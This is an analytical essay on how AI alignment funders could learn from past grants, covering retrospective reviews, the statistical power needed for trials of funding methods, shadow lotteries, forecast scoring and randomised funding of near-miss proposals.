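Alignment funders have published little about how their past grants turned out. The fullest count comes from an outsider, Sempere (2021), who studied the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund made small grants in AI safety and related areas from 2017 until its managers decided to close it in 2026. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reports Sempere's search for public information about 23 of these grants, totaling $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them.

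He judged that six had done better than expected, five about as well as expected and six worse. He found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. So between 48% and 74% of the grants met or exceeded expectations, depending on those six. Some grantees with no visible output had produced unpublished work. People who had already done similar work did noticeably better than the rest. The sample included videos and a community centre in Moscow as well as research, so it can't show which alignment agendas did best.

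Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private because a mistaken public judgement could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That is fair to the grantees, but other funders can't check his ratings or learn from particular cases. A funder could ask applicants to agree in advance to a short public statement of what they end up producing.

Other accounts focus on the worst or best grants, so they can't show how a typical grant did. *Review of past grants* criticises the lack of reports on outcomes and highlights a $100,000 grant for an educational video game that had left no trace online almost two years later. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes only the successes of a programme in which Manifund lets individuals make grants from their own budgets.

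Manifund argues that a grant programme can be judged by its successes alone, because a few big wins can pay for everything else. In 2023 its grantmakers gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with Resolution. Manifund treats the grant as if it were a share in a company and calculates that it grew 53-fold to $7.6m, more than the $5.2m cost of the whole programme. But the increase comes from Coefficient Giving's decision to give Resolution $160m, so the grant would look just as successful if Coefficient were wrong about Resolution. The calculation does show that Manifund's grantmakers found a team before a much larger funder decided to support it.

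Berger (2025), who runs Coefficient, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation had been too slow to expand its technical safety research grants, which came to roughly $50m in 2024. (The $168m in Coefficient's later figures also covers security and fieldbuilding.) The reasons included a shortage of senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Berger thinks the organisation was slow to see that more capable models had made such research more productive.

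This is a serious problem for any rule that learns from past results, including Thompson sampling. An experiment that failed on a weak model in 2022 may be weak evidence about how the same experiment would turn out today. A funder can allow for this by giving old results less weight. Two failures would normally lower a credence of 0.30 to 0.10. If both are two years old and the funder halves the weight of a result each year, the credence falls only to 0.23. The right discount rate will differ between agendas, since a flaw in a proof doesn't become less serious with time.

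The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have also written about their work. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* is mostly about slow responses and other problems for applicants. *Closing the LTFF* gives no grant results, but argues that the fund's track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement. If that is right, funders should record results by evaluator as well as by agenda, so that another fund can use an evaluator's record if they move there.

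### Why trials of funding methods need so many grants

A funder can also test its own procedures, for example by choosing half its grants with a panel and half with a partial lottery. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, worked out what such a trial would need. They wanted 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A difference of that size would move a typical grant from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

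That would take 264 funded projects, 132 for each method. If one application in five succeeds, the funder needs 1,320 applications. In the example, which is based on a British health research programme, 180 suitable applications arrive each year, so choosing the projects takes 7.3 years. The research then takes time to reach patients, and the final results arrive in about year 17.

Most alignment funders make too few grants for a trial like this. The figures in the table are based on the same 90% power and an equal split of the funder's grants between two methods. All the counts except the UK figure are from Manifund.

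| Funder | Grants | Smallest difference it could detect, in standard deviations | Percentile a typical grant would have to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 round | 33 | 1.13 | 87th |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | 60 | 0.84 | 80th |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | 115 | 0.60 | 73rd |
| Coefficient Giving, two funds in 2025 | 232 | 0.43 | 67th |
| BlueDot Impact, to November 2026 | 1,276 | 0.18 | 57th |

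A new way of choosing grants is unlikely to lift a typical project to the 80th percentile, so a trial in one round of the Alignment Project would probably miss the improvement even if the new method were better. BlueDot makes enough grants for a trial, but they are small, and a method that works for them may not work for larger grants.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that funders run trials together. Merle Jacob, who reviewed their paper, doubts that this would help much, because few real funding decisions involve several funders and the funders' different rules would complicate the trial. That objection is weaker in alignment, where funders already share applications and evaluators through Lightcone Commons.

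Trials are much easier if they measure applications or reviews instead of finished projects. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, a call for proposals yields 100 applications and 400 reviews but only ten grants. A funder could learn within one round whether a new scoring form changes the marks for foundational proposals, long before it knew whether the projects worked.

### Cheaper ways to learn

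A funder can find out how a lottery would have changed its choices without holding one. It makes its decisions as usual, then calculates what a draw would have produced. Stafford and colleagues call this a shadow experiment. Suppose 20 of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals had been foundational. A draw for 60 grants would have chosen about 12 foundational proposals, give or take two. If the panel had chosen only six, chance alone would be unlikely to produce so few, and UK AISI could have looked for bias or for real weaknesses in the proposals. But a shadow experiment can't show how the rejected projects would have turned out.

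Recording evaluators' forecasts costs even less. Coefficient Giving's staff have long attached predictions to their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the funder's causes by March 2022 and had scored 743 as true or false. Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. The staff scored 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

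The staff's forecasts were only a little better than always answering 50%. The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time, but they weren't good at telling which events would happen. Most forecasts took them seconds or minutes. They usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better. Some predictions were about whether they would want to renew the grant, which partly measures their own opinion.

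An alignment funder could improve on this by having someone else do the scoring and by asking several evaluators to forecast the same milestones. It would still need many forecasts to judge each evaluator. If a well-calibrated evaluator makes 50 forecasts at 70%, the share that come true could range from about 57% to 83% by chance. The funder should also ask for forecasts about projects the evaluator opposes, since correctly predicting a project's success is stronger evidence of good judgment when it comes from a critic than from a supporter.

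Funders could learn things from random grants to near misses that they can't learn from forecasts. In 2015 Open Philanthropy followed a competition for AI safety grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the $6m available would have left several promising proposals without money, so Open Philanthropy planned to add more. If it had picked some of the near misses at random instead of for their promise, it could have compared those it picked with those it didn't to learn whether a grant made a difference, as New Zealand's lottery did. Comparing the randomly funded proposals with those just above the funding line would have shown whether the panel's ranking predicted success.

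Funding a few proposals that narrowly missed the cutoff loses little money. Suppose a funder gives ten of them $50,000 each, and they are worth 95% as much as the weakest projects it would otherwise have funded. The loss is equivalent to $25,000 out of $500,000. If the proposals are much worse, the loss is larger, but the funder has learned that its ranking works.

Ten projects are far too few, so the funder has to repeat the draw. Lightcone Commons is aiming for monthly rounds. At ten near misses a month, it would reach Stafford and colleagues' 132 in just over 13 months. Once the projects had had time to produce results, it could compare them with a similar number from just above the line. It should hold the draws within each agenda and choose the measure of success before the first one. The Research on Research Institute works with funders on such experiments and publishes a handbook and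 a checklist for those that want to try one.
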